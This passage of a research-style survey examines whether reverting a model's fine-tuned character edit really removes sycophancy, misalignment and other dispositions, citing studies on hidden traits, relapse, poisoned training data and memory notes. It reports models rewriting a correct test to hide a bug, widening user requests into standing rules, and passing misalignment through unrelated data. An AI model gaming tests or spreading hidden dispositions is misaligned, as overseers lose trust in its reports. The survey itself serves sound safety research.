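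1. They had a language model rewrite each passage as plain statements that kept its events and claims but dropped the author's style.
2. They trained an adapter on these statements and extracted its main input directions, which should represent content.
3. They removed those directions from the input to selected layers, and trained a second adapter on the original passages.

The researchers also tested two methods that change only the adapter's weights. In one, they kept the style adapter from acting on the content directions throughout training. The resulting model recognised authors only a little better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and less well than with the full method. The researchers explain that the frozen original weights still passed the content on, so the style adapter could use it despite being perpendicular to the content directions.

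The other method trained an ordinary adapter first and removed the content directions afterwards. It did much worse than the full method on all three collections of texts, apparently because the adapter had stored signs of style along the same directions. This method is closer to undoing fine-tuning, where the network has already learned both facts and dispositions. But recognising authors is only an indirect test of whether style and content have been separated. Even the model trained with the full method could name the right author from the plain statements alone in 27–53% of cases, far more often than by guessing, so either it still relied on content or some style had survived the rewriting.

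A developer would learn more from finding out what a weight change taught the model than from measuring the change's angle. *Imprint Reader* (2026) describes a language model trained to state which fact or behavioural tendency a given weight change taught. Two years of learning would include many facts and tendencies.

### Agreeing with users and listening to evidence

Sycophancy can mean praising a bad poem or agreeing with a false statement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for the weights behind false agreement in two models with seven to eight billion weights. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely sycophantic answers would become if they set it to zero:

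predicted rise in loss = −w × slope of the loss with respect to w

They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest.

The edited models gave in to users less often, even with new questions and phrasings, and their scores on reading, factual knowledge and programming hardly changed. But they also became less willing to revise an answer when an expert, a reference work or a software tool contradicted it, even when the correction was right. The researchers had not used any such corrections to choose the weights. When they searched separately for the weights behind updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. That overlap is substantial, since even repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70–85%.

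The two tendencies also go together in larger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that false agreement is partly an excess of a useful readiness to change an answer in response to new information.

This matters less for a reversion than for an attempt to eliminate sycophancy. If a character edit raised both tendencies, a developer restoring the old character wants both to return to their old levels. Overshooting could leave the model too stubborn to accept corrections. If it keeps its memories as written notes, it might then also give those notes too little weight, though nobody has tested this.

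Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that overpraising people's work depends on the same weights as false agreement. Such flattery may therefore be easier to remove without making a model stubborn.

### Admitting ignorance

When a model should say "I don't know" depends on what it knows, so this disposition is hard to separate from knowledge even in principle. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, fine-tuned two chat models on new facts and then asked them questions they had no way of answering. After ordinary full fine-tuning, human judges found no admissions of ignorance at all, in either model or with any of three sets of facts. With adapters, the rate was at most 15%. One model had originally said it was not aware of any death announced by Kevin Farrell in April 2025. After adapter training on unrelated facts, it answered that the death was Ringo Starr's. (It was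 Pope Francis's.)

A training method called SEAT avoided this loss. It freezes 80% of the weights, chosen at random. It also copies the training examples, replaces the real names with invented ones, and penalises the model if its predictions on these copies drift from the original model's. Both models trained this way still learned the new facts almost perfectly, and they admitted ignorance on 95–100% of the unanswerable questions. They also answered 99% of questions about familiar facts correctly, so they had not simply stopped answering.

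If the habit of admitting ignorance occupied its own weights, freezing those weights should have preserved it best. Shen and colleagues froze the weights that seemed most important for the habit. Without the invented names, this preserved 91% of admissions, compared with 81% for freezing random weights. With the invented names, which showed the model where its old habit still applied, both methods preserved about 95%, so it made almost no difference which weights were frozen.

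Facts and false confidence may even share weights. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained a separate adapter on the history of each of 50 invented users, then asked the model about things the history did or didn't mention. Deng then zeroed each adapter's changes to the query weights, which help determine which earlier words the model draws on, in layers 21 to 35. Correct "never mentioned" answers rose from 40% to 73%, while recall of facts from the history fell from 42% to 22%. Doing the same in layers 5 to 19 changed each score by at most 3 points. The model was a version of Qwen3-4B, in which Tang and Yang found that new facts changed the late layers most.

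However, a model that has lost some facts may say "never mentioned" more often, so this could be one effect rather than two. Deng tested the intervention on only one model, and the unedited adapters recalled 42% of facts in this experiment but 74% in another. The adapters captured users' writing style in Qwen, but in Llama they had almost no advantage in style over looking up passages from the user's history. The study therefore doesn't establish whether style and facts occupy different weights.

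### Dispositions that rest on beliefs

Stylistic dispositions look the easiest to separate from knowledge, including the language, length and format of answers, and possibly a general habit of praise. Refusals of plainly harmful requests also look fairly separable, since some repairs restored them with little loss of performance on an unrelated task. Deference and admissions of ignorance are harder to separate, because a model must judge who is reliable and what it knows in order to defer or admit ignorance appropriately.

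Caution about a particular danger is partly made of a belief. Suppose a model warns people about a drug whenever

concern about harm × believed probability of harm > 0.3

The old model has a concern of 10 and believes the probability is 5%. Their product is 0.5, so the model gives a warning. A character edit lowers its concern to 2, which reduces the product to 0.1, and the warnings stop. Over the next two years, the model learns from new medical trials that the probability is only 1%. If a developer then restores its concern to 10, the product is still 0.1 and the model still gives no warning.

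The reversion has worked, but a test that counts warnings about this drug would record a failure. To bring the warnings back, the developer would have to raise the model's concern above 30, three times its old level, or erase what it learned from the trials. A fairer test would use dangers the model has learned nothing new about since the edit.

The edit might instead have made the model careless by teaching it that the drug is harmless. The developer would then have to remove or correct that belief to restore the model's caution, and a method that preserves everything the model has learned would also preserve its carelessness.

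Tests of knowledge can mislead in a similar way. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which the same training on the same new facts left a model able or unable to retrieve them, depending on which forms of request it had practised earlier. If a reversion changes how a model responds to questions, the model might therefore seem to have lost facts that are still in its weights. A developer should ask for each fact in several ways before concluding that the reversion erased it.

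## Whether a reverted disposition is gone or only hidden

A model that stops flattering people after a reversion may have lost the tendency, or it may still have it along with something that holds it back. Ordinary tests of its answers can't tell these apart. Suppose a network flatters whenever this score is above zero:

flattery score = w × s − b

In the score ws − b, s is how strongly a conversation invites praise, and it is usually 1. In the old checkpoint w is 0 and b is 1, so the score is always −1. A character edit raises w to 4, which raises the usual score to 3. One developer removes the tendency by returning w to 0. Another suppresses it by leaving w at 4 and raising b to 5. Both repaired networks score −1 in ordinary conversation. But if a nervous user shows them a first novel and s rises to 2, the first network still scores −1, while the second scores 3. The safety patches described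 earlier are probably more like the second repair, because they leave the harmful change in the weights.

Researchers look for suppressed tendencies in three ways:

- They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to see whether it still contains something that the answers no longer show.
- They train the network on the unwanted behaviour again and compare how fast it returns with how fast a network that never had it learns it. Lowering b is a smaller job than building up w.
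- They try unusual contexts, especially ones that resemble the material that taught the tendency.

Each result needs to be compared with the old checkpoint's, as in Nadaf's relapse test, because a reverted network only has to resist as well as the old one did.

### Wrappers

Jain, Kirk and colleagues provided early controlled evidence in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) that fine-tuning often hides an ability without deleting it. They trained small networks to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

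Fine-tuning seemed to hide the networks' ability to count a's rather than remove it. The networks stopped outputting the count, but a probe could still recover it from their internal activity. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, switching off 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an intact ability a wrapper. Higher learning rates sometimes did more lasting damage to the old ability.

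They also tested language models that write short children's stories. They taught the models to include plot twists on request, fine-tuned them not to, and then taught them twists again. The control model had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during the last stage, for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
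|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models relearned faster, but the control caught up by 3,000 steps, so a relearning test has to measure the early stage. Two other fine-tuning methods left twists in 31–69% of stories, and relearning quickly from that level is weak evidence that the disposition was hidden. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests very small samples. The training loss is better evidence because it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, to a level that the controls never reached.

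### How long the traces last

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small networks on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped using the other half in their output, but could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt. The networks eventually lost this ability too, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

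The explanation is that the two changes have different causes. The fine-tuning data consistently push the network to stop using the deleted rules, but neither protect nor attack its internal representation of them. That representation wears away through random variation between batches of training data. With learning rate η, a consistent push moves a weight by about ηt in t steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

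consistent push: t ≈ D / η

random pushes: t ≈ (D / η)²

If suppression takes 100 steps and erosion takes 10,000, cutting the learning rate to a third raises these to 300 and 90,000. Luo and colleagues confirmed both relationships at three learning rates. They also delayed or prevented the erosion by pulling the weights back towards their original values during fine-tuning.

They repeated the experiment with a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. French disappeared from its output well before 100 steps, but the damage to its internal handling of French came later. The model recovered French immediately if they put it back into the training data before that damage began, but relearned it much less readily once the damage had begun. They also fine-tuned two small code-writing models to prefer one formatting style, and the two stages were distinct only in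 some cases. They mainly studied fine-tuning that narrows what a model does, so the results may differ for training on new material.

An edited mind's old character may therefore survive under the edit for some time, but two years of further training could wear it away. The same would apply to traces of the edited character after a reversion. But waiting for those traces to fade would be a poor plan, because random drift should also wear away any knowledge that the current training data don't use.

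Research on unlearning also suggests that many edits are shallow. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal activity before and after unlearning and finds little change in the first two thirds of its layers. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) explains how small weight changes near the output can ruin test scores while the underlying features stay intact. But its experiments also include a case where the forgetting looks irreversible and the rest of the model still works.

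*FG-OrIU* (2026) tests image classifiers that had unlearned some classes. After earlier unlearning methods, training a new output layer on data that included the forgotten classes recovered 15–70% of the original performance. After the paper's own method, which also changes the internal features, recovery was not feasible. The lower recovery figures are hard to interpret, because a new output layer can learn some classes from general visual features that the network would have had anyway.

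### What a fast return means

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* that a model relearns a disposition faster than it first learned it, even after other fine-tuning has weakened that disposition. They call this the rehearsal priming effect and observed it for safe behaviour, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of a model's writing.

Their theory explains how two models can behave alike and still relearn at different speeds. In its simplest form, the push from a training example is

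(P⁺ − P⁻) · p

where P⁺ lists how likely each next word is in answers that show the tendency, P⁻ does the same for answers that don't, and p lists what the training data contain. Suppose two models each refuse 5% of harmful requests, and the training data always begin a refusal with "Sorry". One model has had refusal training before and begins 90% of its rare refusals with "Sorry", while the other does so 20% of the time. If neither uses the word when it complies, the push is 0.9 for the model with earlier training and 0.2 for the other, or 4.5 times as strong. The theory only covers small steps, and assumes that training examples keep influencing one another in roughly the same way throughout.

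A disposition's quick return under retraining therefore shows that some trace of the earlier training remains, but in this example the trace is mostly a preference for certain wording. A developer could test for this by retraining on examples that express the same disposition in different words.

Differences in answer length can also make a disposition look more thoroughly removed than it is. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's broad misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

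Rao and colleagues also looked for signs of the change in the weights. An earlier study had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of an adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues saw such turns whether the model was getting better or worse, so this signal couldn't replace a test of behaviour. They tested one model on eight questions, and a language model judged the answers.

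### Contexts that resemble the old training

Unusual contexts can reveal a tendency without further training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one in which the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. When the user mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

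A mixture with much more harmful material gave a similar result. When 90% of the examples were insecure code and 10% were helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the questions asked for answers formatted as code. So adding harmless training data can limit misaligned behavior to certain prompts without removing the underlying disposition.

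The researchers got closer to a reversion by retraining the misaligned GPT-4o, described earlier, on harmless examples. When a prompt resembled the code training, 0.41% of the model's answers were still misaligned, or roughly ten out of 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions. At this rate, a developer who sampled 100 answers would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no misaligned ones. The original model gave none, so the harmless training hadn't fully restored it, but a remnant this small would be tolerable for many purposes.

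An employer who made a model flattering by fine-tuning it on thousands of sales conversations should therefore test it on sales conversations after the reversion. This requires a record of what the training material looked like, though not necessarily all of the material.

### Behaviour that returns by another route

A disposition can also return after an edit that stays in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. One edit suppressed refusals. It used a direction d in the models' internal activity that is associated with refusing, and changed each matrix W that writes to this activity:

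new W = W − d dᵀW

In its full form, this stops the matrix from writing anything along d. The other edit strengthened a direction associated with short answers. The table gives averages over the five models. The supervised fine-tuning used example answers, and the reinforcement learning used a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Measure | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
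|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the effect on refusals, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained a refusal. Reinforcement learning removed 2%, but it used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that the method caused the difference.

In 20 fine-tuning runs, training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. It changed the weights along the edited direction almost three times as much as along random directions, but about 93% of that change was in directions that would not undo the edit, mostly at right angles to it. The models must have recovered their refusals in some way other than by restoring the missing weights, but Glass and colleagues did not trace how.

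A developer therefore can't confirm a reversion by checking that the subtraction is still present in the weights. Glass and colleagues also suspect that repeating the same edit would no longer work, though they did not test this. The result is partly encouraging for someone who wants to restore a model's original character, because these models originally refused, and a few examples in ordinary training data brought much of that refusal back. But the experiment had no control model that had never learned to refuse, so it doesn't show how much of the refusal the models recovered and how much they learned again from scratch.

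Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found a detour of this kind while trying to prevent emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into tens of thousands of features, and picked 20 features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and cure misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, with a penalty for strengthening those features beyond their level in the original model:

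penalty = λ × sum of max(0, feature now − feature in original)²

For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty discouraged decreases instead. Averaged over six subjects, it reduced broad misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the narrow lesson by only about 4%. It separated the two better than most of the emergent misalignment experiments described earlier. But with more passes through the training data, the misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

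The researchers narrowed down the route it had taken:

- Freezing all the layers after layer 20 did not stop the return, so the model did not need changes there.
- Replacing the activity in layer 20 with the original model's, as the model wrote each word, eliminated the misalignment. The signal was therefore already present at that layer.
- A new search in layer 20 found other features that could now cause misalignment. Penalising these as well kept the rate lower during long training.

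So the penalty had blocked one route, and the model learned through others. It was trained on bad advice throughout, which kept pushing it toward those other routes. After a reversion there may be no such pressure, unless the new training material also rewards the edited character. Records of the model's own flattering conversations would do so, and even a small share of them might matter, since refusals made up only 0.1% of Glass and colleagues' data and had a large effect. It would be sensible to repeat the tests of disposition after each later round of training.

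### When the memories carry the disposition

A disposition can also survive outside the weights. Earlier, it seemed that a digital mind could keep its written memories through a reversion and read them with its old character. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested something similar with an AI agent that had a written self-description and a store of memories. The original description called for careful answers that admit uncertainty, and an edited one for quick, decisive answers. Tallam let the agent collect memories under the edited description, then restored the original.

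On a scale for the decisive trait, the agent scored 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 after the edit, and 5.4 after the reversion with its memories kept. By the formula for a removed disposition, this is only

(7.0 − 5.4) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 32%

The experiment was small, with one model and five test tasks, and it changed no weights. The memories also came from users who repeatedly asked for speed and confidence. An agent with its old character might reasonably take those wishes into account, and Tallam did not test an agent that had collected such memories under the original description. Still, anyone who restores a model's weights but keeps its stored memories should test the model with and without access to them.

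### Knowledge the network can no longer reach

Knowledge can also be hidden rather than lost. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, taught language models to name 40 kinds of relation between people, organisations and places, such as a person's city of death. The models learned these relations in eight groups. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B named 97.5% of the first group correctly just after learning it, and none after learning one more group.

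Kim and Choi developed a training method that protects earlier learning by limiting weight changes along directions that earlier inputs used. They trained a smaller Llama on four groups of relations with this protection, then switched it off for the fifth. Accuracy on the earlier groups ended up 80 to 82 points lower than in a model that kept the protection. Yet a new probe, trained on the unprotected model's internal activity, could still distinguish the earlier relations nearly as well as in the protected model. The protected model's probe did not work on this activity, so the information was still there but in a changed form.

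They also protected only the inner layers and let the output layer change freely. That model's own output layer identified 23.8% of the earlier relations from its internal activity, while an output layer from a fully protected model identified 61.8% from the same activity. Correcting the activity along a single direction closed 95% of the gap between the model's own accuracy and that of a new probe. Most of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch between the inner layers and the output.

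A probe's score can also overestimate what a network has learned. When Kim and Choi froze a network's inner layers after the first of the eight groups, a probe still scored 75.4%, compared with 77.2% for a network that had kept learning with protection. The frozen layers had never trained on the later groups, so they must already have been able to separate many of those relations. The same would not be true of new tax rules or the names of new friends, which earlier training could not have supplied.

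A developer can correct for this by probing the old checkpoint as well and using the formula for retained knowledge. Suppose a model's score on a tax test rose from 20 to 80 during its later learning and fell to 32 after a reversion. By its answers, it retained 20% of the new knowledge. Suppose a probe scored 40 on the old checkpoint, 85 on the late model and 76 on the reverted one. By that measure the model retained

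(76 − 40) / (85 − 40) = 80%

Most of the missing tax knowledge would then still be in the network, and the developer might need only a small sample of the old material to make it usable again.

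## Restoring the old weights and teaching the knowledge again

Loading the old checkpoint restores exactly the weights the network had before the edit, so the developer knows the edited disposition is gone and not just hidden. But the network also loses what it has learned since then, and the developer has to teach it that knowledge again from records.

The restored network can keep the records as text and read them when it needs them, as many AI agents do with their notes. Or the developer can train it on the records, which puts the knowledge in its weights. Schwitzgebel's restored Shriya needs both: a friend's account for the facts and practice for her knitting.

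### Reading the records when needed

Giving a model a single fact to read in its prompt works well. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Under lenient marking, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly without help and 91% with the fact in its prompt.

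With two years of records, the system also has to get the right fact into the prompt. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) compared several ways of storing the same history. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and tested two small models, one Llama and one Qwen.

| Form of the records | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
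| Full history | 71% | 91% |
| Passages found by a search | 53% | 56% |
| Notes the model wrote itself | 38% | 47% |
| Notes the other model wrote | 48% | 34% |
| Entries in a fixed format | 85% | 99% |

The fixed format did best, but Goyal and Ray had designed it around the kinds of fact in these histories. Notes did worst, and about 80% of their shortfall came from what the model left out or garbled when writing them. Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, so the writer's skill mattered more than whether the writer and reader were the same model. This is encouraging for a restored model that has to read notes written by its fine-tuned version.

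Notes with missing material are harder to fix. When Goyal and Ray had a model improve the notes without access to the original history, it never reached 90% of the accuracy it had with fresh notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it ran out of room before it finished writing. A model's owner should therefore keep full transcripts, even if the model normally works from notes.

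Notes are less useful for skills, since they can describe a procedure but can't replace practice. *REM* (2026) gave five AI models records of earlier programming work. With the main form of record, the three weaker models solved 1 to 4 percentage points more problems, while the two strongest solved 2 to 9 points fewer, perhaps because the records distracted them from their own reasoning. Most of the models were run only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

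A transcript of an episode preserves every word of the conversation, which is more than human memory does. But reading about an episode doesn't bring back the memory of it, as with Shriya's lost afternoon.

### Training the facts into the weights

Ordinary fine-tuning on facts can damage the character the developer has just restored. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models, each with three to four billion weights, on 9,600 questions and answers. In one version the facts came from documents about energy and engineering, and in the other from biomedical articles published after the models' release. The table shows the average change on five general tests.

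| Test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −44.9 points |
| Reasoning (BBH) | −36.0 points |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | −30.5 points |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | −28.0 points |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | −0.4 points |

The models had picked up the terse style of the training answers, which averaged about 30 tokens. Their typical answer to an instruction shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter to a friend in lowercase, one model replied only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which broke the lowercase rule with its capital P. MMLU didn't reveal this because Shi and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so the models never had to write an answer.

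The remedy, InstructReplay, uses the model's original self as a reference:

1. Before the fine-tune, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions, and the developer saves the answers.
2. Each training step uses 32 of the new questions and answers, and 32 of the saved answers.
3. On the new material, the model learns to predict the correct answer as usual. On the saved answers, it learns to give every possible next word the same probability as the original model does.

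The quantity that training minimises is

total loss = loss on new facts + λ × replay loss

with λ = 0.25. At each position in a saved answer, the replay loss is

sum over all words v of p₀(v) × log(p₀(v) / p(v))

where p₀ is the original model's probability for a word and p is the current model's. Suppose the original gives one word 70% and another 30%. If the current model agrees, the loss is zero. If it has swapped the two probabilities, the loss is 0.7 × log(70/30) + 0.3 × log(30/70), or about 0.34, and training pushes the scores of the two words back towards the original. Where the models agree there is no push, so the penalty hardly interferes with learning facts that don't affect the old answers.

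The average loss on the five tests fell from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models learned the facts roughly as well as before, and gained 15.5 points on new questions about them, compared with 15.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both gains are modest, so one short fine-tune would leave much of the material unlearned.

Shi and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered.

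| What the model trained on besides the facts | Instruction following | Average loss on five tests | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Original's probabilities on the new answers | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Original's probabilities on text it wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Other writers' answers to the general instructions | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
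| Original's own answers, as plain text | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Original's own answers, with its probabilities | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The choice of text on which the model had to match its original self mattered most. Matching on the new answers barely helped, because those answers are short and factual and don't draw on the model's usual manner. Who wrote the replayed answers also mattered, because the model picks up the writer's style. Matching the original model's full probabilities was only slightly better than training on the saved text.

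This approach suits a reversion well because the old checkpoint has the character that the developer wants to protect, and the developer can generate as many answers from it as needed at any time. But the penalty directly protects behaviour only on the kinds of prompt that the developer replays, and Shi and colleagues chose instructions similar to their tests. They didn't measure safe behaviour or character. To protect an honest disposition, a developer should also replay the old checkpoint's responses to bad poems and false statements. Another way to protect the old manner is to train the base model on the records and then add a chat vector, as described earlier.

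### Learning facts one after another

The order of the lessons can matter as much as the protection. O'Neill and colleagues taught their model twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each change into the weights before teaching the next. In one version, they repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats. In the other, they used 24 varied examples for each fact that reworded it, asked about it, drew a consequence from it or contrasted it with common knowledge.

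After the twentieth fact, under strict marking, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46%. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two parts independently.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
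|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

So whether the model retained the first fact depended on how it learned the later ones, and hardly at all on how it had learned the first. Repeating one statement also changed the weights more, which may explain part of the difference. Making successive weight changes nearly perpendicular didn't clearly improve retention.

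Much of the forgotten material was still there in some form. For facts that the model could no longer use at all, a statement of the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability boost from the original lesson. When asked about these facts, the model often gave the content of a more recent one.

Even with varied examples, the model's score on a small set of general questions fell from 81% to 62% over the twenty lessons. Replaying two years of learning in its original order could therefore do a lot of damage, but a developer who has all the records at once can mix them in a single training run. In the earlier experiment with Wikipedia articles, training on everything together kept far more of the facts than merging separate adapters.

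The restored network may also need practice in retrieving facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, two copies of a small model learned the same invented capitals from sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had previously seen other capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, and the other had seen them only as statements. Both could complete the sentences they had learned. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the first copy named 97.7% of the capitals and the second named none. Four times as much training on the new capitals didn't help the second copy.

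The earlier practice worked even with the wrong facts. Practice with incorrect capitals raised accuracy on the list form to 64%, and practice with currencies raised it to 90%. A full rollback removes the effects of any such practice since the edit, so a developer might want to train the network on varied requests before teaching it the lost facts. These requests could use any facts, including ones unrelated to the edited years.

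Teaching a skill again requires examples of the work itself, such as solved tax cases or finished programs, preferably with the steps as well as the results. It is less clear what training could do for memories of particular episodes. A network trained on a transcript might be able to describe what happened without looking it up, but none of these experiments tested whether it would recall the conversation as its own or only know some facts about it.

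### When notes carry the edited character

Although the discussion so far has assumed neutral records, the fine-tuned model wrote many of them itself, and they may bring its dispositions back. In Tallam's small experiment, described in the previous section, restoring an agent's original self-description but keeping its memories undid only about a third of the change in its behaviour.

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of fifty AI agents. Each agent had a fixed personality description and wrote its own memories. When the researchers gave one agent another's memories, its behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent's, slightly further than when they swapped the personality descriptions. Some of this shift is expected, since an agent with different friends and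 plans should act differently. But the result suggests that a model restored to its old weights and given two years of its edited version's memories might behave a lot like the edited version.

Notes can shift a model's dispositions even if nobody has edited its character. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let models write notes after harmless conversations and then gave them the notes in a new session. In some conversations, users described a painful event and asked for kindness. With notes from these conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. In other conversations, users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. With those notes, Claude Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

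The models often recorded a one-time request as a standing rule. If a user told a model to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, for example, the model might write a note that this user never wants to be asked. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. An edited model that tends to flatter would probably write even more slanted notes.

Raw transcripts usually did less harm than notes. In one task, models could hide a fault in a program by rewriting a correct test that had caught it. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 82% of cases when given its own notes from earlier, legitimate repairs, in 1% when given the transcripts of those repairs, and in 3% with no memory. But in some other tasks, transcripts did as much harm as notes.

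A restored model should therefore probably write new notes from the transcripts rather than inherit the edited model's notes. Deleting the suspicious notes may not be enough, because Liang and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded didn't consistently predict how much harm it did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training on text that the edited model wrote could also pass on the dispositions meant to be removed. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes one of their experiments. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal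 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had removed any output that referred to the trait. Misaligned models passed on their misalignment in the same way.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that the two models share. In a simplified version of the argument, let θ be the old checkpoint and *c* the character edit. On any text x, the edit changes the network's outputs by about J*c*, where J lists how sensitive the outputs on x are to each weight. If the restored network now trains to match the edited network's outputs on x, with squared error as the loss, its first step is

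δ = η JᵀJ*c*

where η is the step size. The step's component in the direction of the edit depends on

*c* · δ = η |J*c*|²

which is never negative. The network therefore moves towards the edit whenever the edit changed its outputs on x at all, whatever x is about. The argument covers only small changes, and it needs both networks to have the same J. A network with other starting weights has a different J, so its step could point anywhere relative to *c*.

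The fine-tuned model started from the same checkpoint as the restored model, so the text it generates is the kind of training data most likely to bring back its dispositions in the restored model.

Later research found that more than simple preferences can pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A copy trained on this model's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for male names. A developer could easily overlook a disposition that appears only under such a narrow condition. Skills can pass too. A teacher model trained to count letters gave ordinary answers to unrelated requests, and training a copy on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%, and the copies fell short of their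 teachers in all of these experiments.

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested a broader disposition. They made a version of Llama-3.1-8B misaligned by fine-tuning it on one narrow kind of bad answer. They then had it answer harmless questions on many subjects, used another model to filter out any answers that still looked misaligned, and trained a copy of the ordinary Llama on the rest.

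| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teacher | 83.3% |
| Copy trained on the teacher's filtered answers | 57.6% |
| Copy trained on the teacher's solutions to maths problems | 25.6% |

The copy trained on filtered answers picked up about two thirds of the teacher's misalignment, while the copy trained on maths solutions picked up about a quarter, despite having six times as many examples. Some faintly bad advice may have slipped through the filter, which would help explain the first figure. Even so, an edited model's technical work is probably safer training material than its conversations.

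The effect also works in the other direction. When Askin and colleagues had an ordinary model teach the misaligned models, using general questions with no special focus on safety, misalignment fell close to its original level. A developer could similarly use the old checkpoint as a teacher instead of rolling back to it, and so keep the current network's knowledge. But the researchers didn't measure whether the models retained the other things they had learned, so some of that knowledge may have been lost.

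### What filtering and rewriting can do

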